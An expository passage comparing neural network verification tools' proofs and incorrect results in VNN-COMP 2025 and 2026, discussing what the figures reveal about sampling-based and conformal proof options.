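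*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports scores under two rules. One required a counterexample to violate the property exactly when the organisers reran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ because rounding differs between machines. In 2026, only an exact counterexample counted against a tool that had reported a proof. The table gives the number of proofs credited to each tool in the regular track, followed by its number of incorrect results.

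| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 747 / 0 | 728 / 19 | 1,028 / 0 |
| n2v | did not enter | did not enter | 632 / 0 |
| CORA | 926 / 2 | 908 / 20 | 878 / 1 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 / 55 | 740 / 437 | 204 / 2 |

With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as incorrect because counterexamples from other tools contradicted them. The descriptions of NNV and the summary tables don't show whether any of these proofs came from the conformal option. CORA, which encloses the outputs deterministically, lost 18 proofs in the same way, so borderline cases and rounding can cause losses of this size without any probabilistic step.

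The 2026 results list no incorrect answers for NNV or n2v, so no exact counterexample contradicted an answer from either conformal option. This is weak evidence for the method, because Ladner and colleagues don't state which answers, if any, came from it. NNV solved no properties in the VGGNet16, YOLO or vision transformer benchmarks, which include some of the large or complex networks where a conformal option would be most useful.

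On SoundnessBench, n2v found 14 counterexamples but returned no proofs, so its conformal option could not have produced a false proof there. It returned 20 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark, but that benchmark's designers had removed the properties they could refute with a long PGD attack, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools.

SobolBox shows more directly what can happen when a tool infers proofs from sampled outputs. It samples inputs, uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes, and reports that a property holds if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox doesn't use conformal calibration, so its errors don't measure the error rate of NNV's option. But the 2025 results show how many answers of this kind can fail when other tools search for counterexamples.

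In 2026, SobolBox solved 19 of the 21 properties in a benchmark of image-generating networks with only five inputs, and its other two answers were incorrect. It earned 190 points for the correct answers and lost 300 for the errors, so its total was −110 and its score for the benchmark was zero.

Deterministic tools also made mistakes. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results in 2026 and nnenum had 58, although these figures may include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. A worst-case theorem protects a user only if the software implements it correctly. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that no counterexample exists. A calibrated region could not meet that requirement, because its evidence is a sample of runs.
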